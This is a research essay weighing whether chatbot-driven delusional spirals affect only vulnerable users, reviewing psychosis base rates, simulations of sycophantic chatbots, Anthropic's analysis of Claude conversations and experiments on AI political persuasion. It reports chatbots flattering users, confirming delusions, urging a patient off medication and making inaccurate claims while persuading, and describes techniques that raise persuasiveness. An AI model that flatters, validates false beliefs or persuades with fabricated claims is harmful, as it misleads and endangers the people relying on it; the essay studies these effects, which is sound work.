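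This estimate is rough. Jongsma and colleagues looked at people aged 18 to 64, and 79% of the studies they reviewed came from Europe, whereas chatbot users live all over the world and many are teenagers. Their margin of error runs from 22.0 to 31.7 cases per 100,000, so the expected number among a billion users could be between 220,000 and 317,000.

That range is a problem for the sceptics as well. Suppose Alexander's strict estimate is correct and chatbots make one healthy person in 100,000 psychotic each year. Among a billion users that comes to 10,000 people, enough to justify the headlines. Yet it would raise the incidence of psychotic disorders only from 26.6 to 27.6 per 100,000, well within the margin of error. A clinic that normally sees 100 new patients with psychosis a year would see about four more. Torous has seen no wave of new cases, but we should expect that whether chatbots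 cause 10,000 cases a year or none. His experience does rule out a much larger effect, such as a doubling.

Comparing rates over time could in principle detect a small rise, but only within one health system, because rates depend heavily on how cases are counted. Jongsma and colleagues found that studies based on population registers, which cover every contact with a health system, reported far higher rates of some disorders than studies that counted people arriving at a service for the first time. A difference that large would hide any plausible chatbot effect. Even if rates clearly rose, other causes would be hard to rule out, because almost everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time.

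Coincidence accounts for the number of cases and for the presence of chatbots in them, but not for why Allan Brooks gave up his belief soon after Gemini contradicted it. An illness that happened to begin during a conversation with ChatGPT would not normally end because another chatbot disagreed.

The timing of the Vanderbilt cases is more ambiguous. Twenty-four of the 28 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. A little over half of the study period fell after the release, so about 16 cases would have come after it if they had been evenly spread. But far more people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians had begun to hear about AI psychosis and may have been more likely to record it.

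### A vulnerability that nobody had seen

Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients, 17 (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of the patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use and 18% of the everyday users. The three groups did not differ significantly in their histories of hospital treatment or medication.

Sheffield's explanation, given to Psychiatric News, is that early psychosis is confusing and people in it are "hungry for answers". A person who has lived with schizophrenia for 20 years has probably learned to distrust certain thoughts and has a psychiatrist to call. Someone having these thoughts for the first time has neither that experience nor a psychiatrist, but can discuss them with a chatbot at any hour. Another possible explanation is that clinicians interview first-episode patients at greater length, so they have more chances to hear about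 a chatbot and record it.

Sheffield's account partly supports the sceptics, because the illness begins before the chatbot makes it worse. But it also shows that "already vulnerable" can include people whose illness has only just appeared. The chatbot amplified an existing illness in 18 of the 28 cases, and 17 of the patients were in a first episode, so at least seven were in both groups. Before that episode, a screening question about past diagnoses would not have identified them.

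A predisposition can exist without anyone being able to see it in advance, but sceptics can too easily infer one from the outcome. If falling into a spiral proves that a user was vulnerable, the claim that only vulnerable people are affected becomes true by definition, and no case could count as evidence that healthy people are at risk. To test that claim, researchers would need to measure users' risk before they start using a chatbot, for instance from family history, and then see who falls into a spiral.

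In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, describe a case of new-onset psychosis in a 26-year-old, but warn that reports of this kind often leave it unclear whether a chatbot induced an illness or worsened one. López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, reports that the young woman had worked on large language models, the systems that underlie chatbots. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and after a run of bad nights she hoped that a chatbot could bring him back in digital form. It told her that she was not crazy. Her professional knowledge of how chatbots worked did not protect her. Grief and lack of sleep had made her vulnerable, but both could happen to almost anyone.

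Alexander also attributes part of the vulnerability in the milder cases to a person's situation. He compares these cases to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which a psychotic person's delusion takes hold in someone who lives with them and hardly talks to anyone else. The second person is usually not ill in the ordinary sense and generally recovers once the two are separated. A heavy chatbot user can become just as isolated, although the strange idea typically starts with the user rather than the chatbot. On this view, some users have no special weakness beyond odd ideas that their friends would normally have laughed at. In a smaller number, excitement and lost sleep then trigger a real manic episode, which makes it even harder to sleep.

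People also get into trouble with chatbots when they aren't seeking comfort. Morrin and colleagues collected 185 reports of harm from chatbots, 102 of which involved delusional beliefs. According to Lee's summary, people used chatbots for companionship in 20% of cases, emotional support in 18%, creative work and leisure in almost 20%, and work or study in 16%. People reported these harms themselves and nobody verified them, so the percentages are only rough.

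"Few" can also be misleading. The base rate of 26.6 per 100,000 a year, sustained from age 18 to 64, adds up to about 1.25%, or one person in 80. Among a billion users, that would be more than 12 million people who have had a psychotic disorder or will develop one between those ages. This figure excludes people with a raised risk who never fall ill. The sceptics may be right that the danger is limited to this group, but it would still be larger than the population of Sweden, and most of its younger members would not know they belonged to it.

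### What the chatbot is still responsible for

A predisposition may explain why one user broke down and another did not, but it doesn't make the chatbot's replies any better. If Anyone Builds It lists the case of a woman who was managing her schizophrenia well until ChatGPT convinced her that her doctors had misdiagnosed her and that she should stop taking her medication. She did, and went into crisis. She was predisposed, but the chatbot also persuaded her of something specific and harmful. The belief that doctors got a diagnosis wrong isn't bizarre, and many healthy people have held it, sometimes correctly.

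Experiments that hold the user constant show that the choice of model matters. Nicholls and colleagues gave five leading models simulated conversations in which a user's delusions grew deeper. Some models became less safe as the conversation went on, while others intervened more firmly. Since the simulated user was equally deluded each time, the difference must lie in the models. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that GPT-5 handled prompts suggesting psychosis better than the free version of ChatGPT that most people used, though neither did well. The paper adds that people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor, in which case they would also be more likely to use the free version and get its worse replies.

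Østergaard concludes that it is a mistake to let companies decide for themselves whether their chatbots are safe enough. A sceptic about mass manipulation can agree, because harm to vulnerable users is a reason to protect them but does not show that chatbots could manipulate the general public.

### Why healthy people should be hard to move

To extend their explanation of the known cases to a deliberate manipulator, the sceptics also need a reason to think that everyone else would resist one. Many cite the French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that humans are much less gullible than most people think.

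Mercier begins with evolution. If listeners had regularly lost out by believing what others told them, they would have stopped listening, and talking would have been pointless. Since people do talk, they must be reasonably good at telling useful messages from harmful ones. Mercier calls this ability "open vigilance". People compare a new claim with what they already believe, and want reasons if it does not fit. They also consider whether the speaker is in a position to know and shares their interests. When they are too tired or distracted to do this, Mercier thinks they fall back on their existing opinions. Wearing someone down should therefore make them stubborn, rather than compliant as the popular idea of brainwashing predicts.

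Much of the book is about mass persuasion that failed. Election campaigns change very few votes. Nazi propaganda worked mainly on Germans who were already antisemitic. Demagogues tend to succeed by telling a crowd what it already wants to hear. Even when false beliefs spread, most believers do little about them. The Pizzagate rumour of 2016 held that powerful people were abusing children in a Washington restaurant. One believer turned up with a rifle, but the great majority did nothing you would expect of someone who really thought children were in danger.

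Some people who worry about the risks of AI have reviewed the experiments on influence and similarly concluded that AI systems able to talk individuals into almost anything are unlikely to be a serious threat at present, because the famous techniques are weak. Persuading someone to grant a small favour before asking for a large one accounts for only 2% or 3% of the variation in whether people comply. Making an outrageous request before a modest one gets more people to agree to the modest one, but does not reliably get more people to do what they agreed to. The 1957 experiment that made subliminal advertising famous was fabricated. Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy notorious for claiming to target voters by their psychological profiles, admitted that it had not used the profiles in Donald Trump's presidential campaign.

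The findings on flattery are the most relevant to chatbots. In a 1996 meta-analysis of 69 studies, Gordon found that flattering people makes them like the flatterer more, but that being liked does not necessarily get the flatterer what he wants. If the same is true of AI, a sycophantic chatbot may get a user to like it without gaining much power to direct what the user believes.

This argument fits the modest record of human propaganda, but it fits Brooks less well. He was vigilant enough to ask ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the discovery was real. By Mercier's own criteria ChatGPT was a sensible source to consult, since it had extensive mathematical knowledge and no obvious stake in the answer. Comparing each new claim with his existing beliefs did not help Brooks either, because the conversation moved in small steps from the digits of pi to breaking the world's encryption, and each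 claim needed to be plausible only to someone who had accepted the one before. He also acted on his belief by writing to the National Security Agency, whereas most people who believed in Pizzagate did nothing about it. One case can't overturn Mercier's account, but it shows a way past vigilance that doesn't depend on the target being stupid and doesn't obviously depend on his being ill.

Some experiments on influence also found very large effects on ordinary people. In Solomon Asch's studies in the 1950s, participants judged which of several lines matched another in length, after everyone else in the room had given the same plainly wrong answer. They went along with the group about a third of the time. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, 65% of participants obeyed instructions to give what they believed were electric shocks, all the way up to the maximum voltage. Participants in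 both experiments were much more likely to resist when someone else did. With a single dissenter in the room, conformity in Asch's experiment fell to between 5% and 10%, and when two other people refused to go on, only 10% of Milgram's participants continued to the end.

Someone who talks to a chatbot alone has nobody present to disagree. A friend or relative might do so later, but there is almost no research on whether they can talk a person out of a belief that a chatbot keeps reinforcing. The people who found the standard persuasion techniques weak are more worried about dependence that builds up over months. Their experiments were mostly brief encounters and were not designed to measure it. The experiments also used human persuaders, and AI systems have since outperformed some of the best of those.

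The rarity of cases also doesn't show how resistant people are, because the rate is measured across all users, and most of them were never exposed to this kind of conversation. Most people ask a chatbot about recipes or spreadsheets and have never spent 300 hours being told that they are a genius. Suppose that one user in 1,000 has a conversation like Brooks's in a given year. Alexander's looser estimate of one case per 10,000 people would then mean that a tenth of those exposed were affected. If one user in 100 has such a conversation, it would be one in 100 of those exposed. Both exposure rates are invented for illustration, because no company has published the real one.

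Sceptics can reasonably reply that Brooks chose to keep typing, and that a willingness to spend three weeks in such a conversation may itself be the vulnerability. Most people, they would say, would get bored and stop. Perhaps they would, but even an accurate count of cases cannot show this, because the users who had long conversations chose to have them.

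## Whether ordinary users are affected in a milder way

Even if delusional spirals are rare, other users may be unaffected, or flattery may shift the beliefs of nearly all of them by amounts too small for a friend or doctor to notice. In the second case, the spirals are only the cases large enough to see. The difference matters for manipulation because someone who wants to swing an election would gain little from a few people losing touch with reality and would need to shift many people's views slightly.

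### Two models that predict the same cases

Under a separate-group model, a small part of the population has a trait that makes them respond to a sycophantic chatbot, and nobody else responds. Peanut allergy roughly fits this model, because peanuts are dangerous to a few people and don't make everyone else slightly allergic. Under a continuum model, susceptibility varies by degrees, as height does. Everyone who uses the chatbot shifts a little, but only people who were already near the extreme cross the point where a family or hospital would notice.

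If susceptibility follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and 1 person in 10,000 lies above the threshold for a delusion, the threshold is 3.72 standard deviations above the average. A standard deviation measures how widely people differ, and for men's height it is about 7 centimetres. If chatbots raise everyone's susceptibility by 0.2 standard deviations, which for height would be 1.4 centimetres, the threshold is 3.52 standard deviations above the new average, and about 2.2 people in 10,000 are over it. The number of cases would more than double, although nobody would notice the change in a typical user.

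The separate-group model can produce the same number. Suppose 100 people in 100,000 have the trait, and 10 of them would have become deluded without chatbots. If chatbots raise this to 22, the rate is again 2.2 in 10,000, but the other 99,900 people are unaffected. We therefore cannot tell which model is right by counting cases.

Examining the patients does not help much to distinguish the two models either. In the continuum example, the extra people all started at least 3.52 standard deviations above the average in susceptibility, higher than 99.97% of the population. A psychiatrist who took a careful history would probably find a predisposition in most of them. The sceptics' observation that most known cases involve earlier problems therefore fits both models.

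The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made the general argument in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), which compared the blood pressure of Kenyan nomads with that of London civil servants. Blood pressure varied in much the same way within each group, but the London readings were higher throughout the range. Comparing Londoners with one another will not show why their blood pressure is generally higher than the nomads', because a cause that affects all Londoners equally does not produce differences among them.

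Rose also imagined a country in which everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day. Researchers there would find that lung cancer patients smoked no more than healthy people, and would conclude that the disease was genetic. Chatbots with a billion users are starting to become similarly common. As more people use them, personal vulnerability will explain more of the difference between users who fall ill and users who don't, even if chatbots contributed to every case.

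This doesn't show that a general shift has happened, only that one could be hidden, and the same arithmetic limits how large it could be. On the continuum model, an average shift of about 0.19 standard deviations would double the base rate of psychosis, which is 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year, and clinics would probably have noticed that. If chatbots add only one case per 100,000, as Scott Alexander's strict estimate implies, the average shift is about 0.01 standard deviations, equivalent to a difference in height of less than a millimetre.

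These figures are only right if the bell curve is accurate at its far end, where it is hard to check, and they average heavy users with people who only ask for recipes. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the view that both the spirals are the extreme end of a continuum and chatbots are pushing the typical user a long way towards delusion.

Psychiatrists have some evidence that delusional ideas vary by degree. In 2004, Peters and colleagues published a 21-item questionnaire that measures such ideas in the general population. Drawing on that work, Mehta and colleagues write that delusional beliefs are fairly common among people who are not ill. Clinical delusions differ mostly in how much the person thinks about them, how convinced the person is and how much distress they cause. Mehta and colleagues suggest that chatbots may turn a harmless odd idea into a clinical delusion by leading the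 user to spend more time on it and believe it more strongly.

Even if odd ideas vary smoothly across the population, some people may still form a separate group. Height varies smoothly too, yet a few very short people owe their height to a single rare genetic condition. Dohnány and colleagues think that the feedback loop between user and chatbot can operate in almost anyone, but that people with mental illness are probably at greater risk. People with psychosis, for example, tend to form confident beliefs on very little evidence.

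### Perfect reasoners who become certain of a falsehood

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether a delusional spiral requires any weakness in the user. They simulated a perfect reasoner, or ideal Bayesian, who changes her confidence in a claim by exactly as much as the evidence warrants under probability theory.

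She is trying to decide whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and begins with even odds. In fact they are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, such as news stories. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
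3. The chatbot reports one of them. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic reply gives whatever would most strengthen the opinion that the user has just stated, even if this means inventing it.
4. The user updates her confidence, on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

The sycophancy rate is the probability that any given reply is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues varied it from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became 99% sure of the falsehood.

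Each reply multiplies or divides the user's odds on the falsehood by 1.5 (60% over 40%), so she becomes 99% confident in it once 12 more replies have pointed to the falsehood than to the truth. With an impartial chatbot, this happens in fewer than 1% of conversations. With a chatbot that is always sycophantic, half of users become certain of the falsehood. The rate rises with the share of sycophantic replies, and is already significantly above the impartial level when that share is one in ten. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put the share at between 50% and 70% for leading models.

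The simulated chatbot supports whatever opinion the user stated last and has no aim of convincing her of anything. A user who happens to lean toward the wrong opinion after a few rounds will state it more often, receive more support for it and lean further. Chandra and colleagues also tried a chatbot that invented evidence at random. It misled some users too, but generally fewer, because its errors did not depend on their opinions.

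They then tested two remedies. One restricted the chatbot to true facts but let it choose which ones to report. If a user says that vaccines are dangerous and the chatbot has two true stories to choose from, a sycophantic chatbot can give her one that seems to support her unless both point the other way. It will succeed 64% of the time, whereas an impartial chatbot would give her such a story 40% of the time. The restriction made spirals rarer but did not eliminate them.

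The other remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, so that she could estimate how often it flattered her and discount its replies. This also made spirals much rarer. At sycophancy rates from 10% to 50%, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. They became less common at higher rates because constant flattery is easy to detect. When the user had been warned, a chatbot limited to true facts caused more spirals than one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selective truth is harder to spot.

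All of the simulated users at a given setting were identical, yet purely by chance some became certain of the truth and others of the falsehood. Neither the separate-group model nor the continuum model includes this possibility, which weakens the argument that if a chatbot affects only a few people, those people must have been different beforehand.

Real people can probably resist delusional spirals better than the perfect reasoner that Chandra and colleagues regard as an upper limit. The unwarned user in their model reasons perfectly, but from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. A person who ignores everything a chatbot tells him reasons poorly by Bayesian standards, but he will never spiral. Hugo Mercier's argument that people are not gullible rests largely on this kind of stubbornness.

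The even starting odds also matter, because few people begin by thinking it as likely as not that they have discovered a new mathematics. A simulated user who gave that idea one chance in 1,000 would hardly ever voice it, so even a completely sycophantic chatbot would mostly confirm her doubts. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a more sceptical starting point makes spirals rarer. Their model therefore fits disputed questions, on which a user might start near the middle, better than it fits delusions. The simulated user also has no friends and no other source of information. How often real people spiral with today's chatbots remains an open question, as The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* notes.

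A simulation also cannot show that a real user's beliefs depend on what the chatbot writes. Mehta and colleagues' analysis of the Stanford logs suggests that they do but does not prove it. The researchers also point out that contradicting a delusion often fails, so we cannot assume that a chatbot that argued with those 19 users would have helped them more.

They estimate that the chatbot's immediate influence varied from user to user by only about half of its average size, so a few strong responders probably did not produce the whole effect. This does little to settle the choice between the models, because all 19 users had come to harm and the separate-group model would place all of them in the group.

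### Sycophancy in general samples

Experiments on people who were not chosen because they had been harmed are more useful. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects. The researchers first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, using only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

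Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own for eight turns with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved. Participants who received approval felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined quarrels and by 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively.

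A small vulnerable group could not have produced these results. In the real conflicts, the average difference in how right participants felt was 1.04 points on a scale from 1 to 7. One person's rating could shift by at most 6 points, so at least a sixth of participants must have responded to what the chatbot told them, and the true share is probably much higher. If only one person in 100 were susceptible, the average difference could be at most 0.06 points.

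The comparison, though, was with a disapproving chatbot rather than a neutral one, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving chatbot persuading people to admit fault. Cheng and colleagues found a neutral condition hard to create because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

They conclude that "almost anyone can be susceptible". That goes a little further than their data, since an average effect does not show that everyone was affected. But they found no small group, defined by the traits they measured, that accounted for the effect, and it persisted after they controlled for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI. The effect was stronger among people who liked AI in one experiment, and among people who thought the adviser was objective in another. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgement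 just as much.

A similar pattern appears in conversations about politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbot also raised participants' opinion of their own intelligence and empathy compared with other people's. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot and thought it was unbiased.

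Rathje and colleagues attributed the hardening of people's opinions to a one-sided presentation of facts. Validation explained only why people enjoyed the conversations. Chandra and colleagues saw a similar result in their simulation when they limited the chatbot to true facts. Rathje's finding also suggests that removing a chatbot's compliments would make it less pleasant to use but not much less influential.

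All of these conversations were brief. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues) included a three-week study with a sample that matched the US census. Sycophantic chatbots kept making participants feel good, but did not make them humbler about their opinions or closer to other people. Participants became less satisfied with their real social lives. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, they also expected that feeling understood by the people closest to them would take more effort, and they felt less need to discuss the problem further. This is worrying because friends and relatives are the people most likely to tell someone that an idea is wrong.

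In 2025 OpenAI and MIT reported a four-week trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT daily. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk. According to Dohnány and colleagues, this trial and a companion study linked heavy use to loneliness, isolation and emotional dependence, and a subset of very isolated participants accounted for these outcomes. Lonely people may simply have chosen to talk more, but the concentration of these outcomes in one subset is still some evidence for the separate-group model, at least for loneliness.

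### A week of conversations with Claude

Experiments show how a sycophantic chatbot can affect people, but not how often people encounter one. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. A version of Claude rated each conversation for "reality distortion potential", the risk that it would leave the user with false beliefs. The table gives the frequencies that Anthropic published.

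| Rating | What the chatbot typically did | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Flattered the user or let a small factual error pass | 1 in 60 |
| Moderate | Validated a questionable belief or gave biased information | 1 in 245 |
| Severe | Confirmed a delusional belief or gave invented information | 1 in 1,300 |

The severe category is broader than delusion, because it includes plain fabrication. The boundaries between the levels are also blurred. Sharma and colleagues checked the ratings against human ones and found that more than 95% were within one level of each other. But the scale has only four levels, and two ratings could be that close even if one reader considered a conversation moderate and another considered it severe.

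Most of these conversations only had the potential to mislead. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100. Such a user might tell Claude that it had opened their eyes, or might send someone an angry message because of what it had said. The researchers think the true rate is higher, since people do not always go back and tell the chatbot what they did next.

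The figures count conversations, not people. The 19 users in the Stanford logs had about 250 conversations each, so a few heavy users could account for many of the severe cases. But someone who has several conversations a day also has several chances a day to encounter a mild case.

The results fit the continuum model, but only weakly support it. Mild cases are far more common than severe ones, and the risk rose fairly steadily with how vulnerable the user seemed, without a sudden jump at the top. However, a scale with only four levels will make almost any pattern look gradual. The same version of Claude also rated the user's vulnerability and the distortion from the same text, so a troubled conversation may have scored high on both for that reason alone.

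The beliefs most often at risk of distortion in the conversations were about what other people were thinking, such as when the chatbot declares that a user's partner is clearly a narcissist. Sycophantic validation was the most common cause. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind, whether to the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Cheng and colleagues also studied personal conflicts, so their experiment probably reflects something that happens often in ordinary use.

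Users rarely object. They gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risk more often than to others. People who had acted against their own values on Claude's advice tended to regret it and rate the conversation poorly, but people who had adopted a false belief and acted on it kept rating their conversations well. Anthropic also observes that these users played an active part, asking for verdicts and scripts and usually accepting what they got. People who are happy with a false belief will not report a problem, so it is hard to measure a mild effect by asking them.

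### "Only psychologically susceptible humans"

The title of one study, *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the risk is confined to a separate group. In the study, 770 members of an Italian online panel talked to a chatbot once a week for four weeks, in ten-turn conversations about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Most participants remained about as convinced of their original position from one week to the next, and those who began with strong convictions rarely lost them.

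Carrillo and colleagues measured participants' personality and attitudes, then looked for traits that predicted how much participants said their opinions had changed. The "psychologically susceptible" participants were those who trusted AI more, were more agreeable and extraverted, and had a greater "need for cognition", meaning they enjoyed thinking hard. The term has no clinical meaning here. A great many people fit this description, and they are not obviously fragile.

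The word "only" is not justified either. These traits all vary by degree, and the analysis does not identify a level below which the chatbot had no effect. Many participants rated their change of opinion between 60 and 90 on a 100-point scale, which would be unlikely if only a small minority were susceptible. But the study had no comparison group without a chatbot. The researchers also didn't ask about conviction until after the first conversation, so they would have missed any change during it. Self-reports are also a weak measure, for the reason Anthropic's data suggest. Carrillo and colleagues treat the answers as a feeling of having been influenced, which may not last.

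The Italian study's evidence that convictions are stable supports the sceptics more than its title does. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people likewise reported almost no change in their opinions after debating a chatbot that had been given one. But neither study tested flattery. The Italian conversations were also nearly the opposite of Allan Brooks's, because the design encouraged participants to reflect on flaws in reasoning and, for the first three rounds, offered them ready-made replies such as a request to check whether the chatbot was sure.

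### Whether a mild effect is a mild delusion

A woman who finishes a conversation more certain of her views on gun control, or more certain that her sister started an argument, is not slightly deluded, because many people around her would agree with her and she may change her mind next week. The closest parallel to delusion in the experiments is the boost to self-regard that Rathje and colleagues found. Delusions of grandeur also involve an inflated view of oneself, but thinking oneself somewhat cleverer than average is far less extreme than thinking oneself a prophet.

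The mild effect and the delusions may still have a common cause. To return to Rose's example, high blood pressure makes a stroke more likely, but a stroke is a different kind of problem. Everyday sycophancy may likewise make many users a little more certain. In a few, that certainty may combine with isolation, lost sleep or a predisposition and trigger an illness that then follows its own course. If so, the continuum model is right about the mild effect, while something closer to the separate-group model is right about delusions. This mixture fits the evidence better than either model alone.

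A trial could test whether chatbots affect ordinary users in a milder way without causing psychosis in anyone. Researchers could assign volunteers from the general population to a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot for several weeks, much as Ibrahim and colleagues did. They would give the volunteers a questionnaire like that of Peters and colleagues before and after, and withdraw anyone whose scores rose sharply. Nearly everyone's score should rise slightly if delusional ideas lie on a continuum that chatbots affect, whereas most scores should stay the same and a few should rise sharply if only a separate group responds.

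The mild effect is more useful to a manipulator than delusions are, because it reaches people who still vote, work and keep their friends. In these experiments, though, sycophancy pushed people further in the direction they already favoured. That would help a manipulator deepen an existing division within a country, but it would not be enough to make either side believe something new.

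## What deliberate AI persuasion achieves in ordinary people

Unlike the delusional spirals, controlled experiments can show whether a chatbot can persuade people of a belief that someone else chose in advance. Researchers give a chatbot a position to argue for, let it talk to paid volunteers who weren't selected for vulnerability, and measure the volunteers' views before and after.

Participants usually rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The effect is the percentage-point difference in average agreement between people who talked to the persuading chatbot and a comparison group who did not. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in ten went from total disagreement to total agreement. The average is the same in both cases, so it helps to know how much each person moved.

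### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest of these studies. Almost 77,000 UK adults took part, and 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation, they raised agreement with the chatbot's side by 9.4 points overall and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed.

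The researchers then altered the chatbots to see what raised those figures.

| Change to the chatbot | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| For open models, a second model that picks the most persuasive of a dozen draft replies | 2.3 |
| An instruction to argue from facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
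| The same draft-picking method for commercial models | 0.6 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

The last row shows that telling the model a user's starting opinion, age and politics added less than half a point. This is surprising because many people expect AI to persuade by tailoring its message to each person. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. But a chatbot can learn far more from months of someone's confidences than from a few survey answers, so these results only show that tailoring based on such limited information does little.

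Draft-picking raised the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, the same level as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released the previous August. Safeguards on the biggest commercial models would not stop someone who did this at home.

The number of checkable factual claims the chatbots made was the best clue to how they persuaded people. Each extra claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Telling the model to appeal to the user's moral values, or to listen sympathetically as some door-to-door canvassers do, worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

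The extra facts were often wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to argue from evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining every setting that increased persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, and people who opposed its position by 26.5, with three in ten of its claims inaccurate. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making more claims rather than the cause of the persuasion, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one that wasn't.

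### Debaters, canvassers and campaign advertisements

Nine points is hard to interpret without knowing what a person could achieve in the same few minutes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten British policies by comparing AI models with canvassers and debaters. Participants typed to a partner for about 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell them whether it was a person or a model. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

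Members of the public who acted as persuaders moved their partners by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. The AI models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, moved theirs by about 13 points. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI average. Debaters who came back for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve.

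The AI was only as persuasive as the coached debaters when the researchers slowed it to human speed, with replies of about 50 words that each arrived after a minute and a half. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation at that speed, compared with about 37 at full speed.

Another finding fits poorly with Hugo Mercier's account of vigilance. Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. One possible reason is that few people know enough about ten areas of policy to check 37 claims in 15 minutes.

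A small susceptible minority could not account for the study's results. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a human. The AI's lead over humans was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups examined.

AI persuasion also led people to give more money. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the comparison group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence. A pound is a small sum, but the result shows that the effect isn't limited to questionnaire answers.

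Political campaigns rely more on advertisements than on debaters. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. Within months, newer models were more persuasive than advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports an August 2025 experiment with 12,988 Americans, including a control group that watched an unrelated video. Talking to a chatbot raised support for charging illegal immigrants the same lower college fees as state residents by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement. It raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement. The 5.9 figure is an adjusted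 estimate from the 2025 study, because a technical fault left participants looking at a blank page.

These numbers look bigger than Hackenburg's partly because they count people who moved from opposition or indifference to support, so a one-step move from "neither" to "agree" counts in full. The 2026 advertisement study also found no general benefit from arguing with facts. Instructing GPT-4.1 to do so cut its effect from 17.1 points to 12.7, so the link between information and persuasion may hold less widely than the British experiments suggest.

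### Voters who have already made up their minds

Most people have no firm opinion on college fees for immigrants. Nearly every American has one on Donald Trump.

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish national election. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people rated their preference from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That was roughly four times the average effect of the advertisements that researchers had tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. David Rand,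 a senior author on the Nature study, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect".

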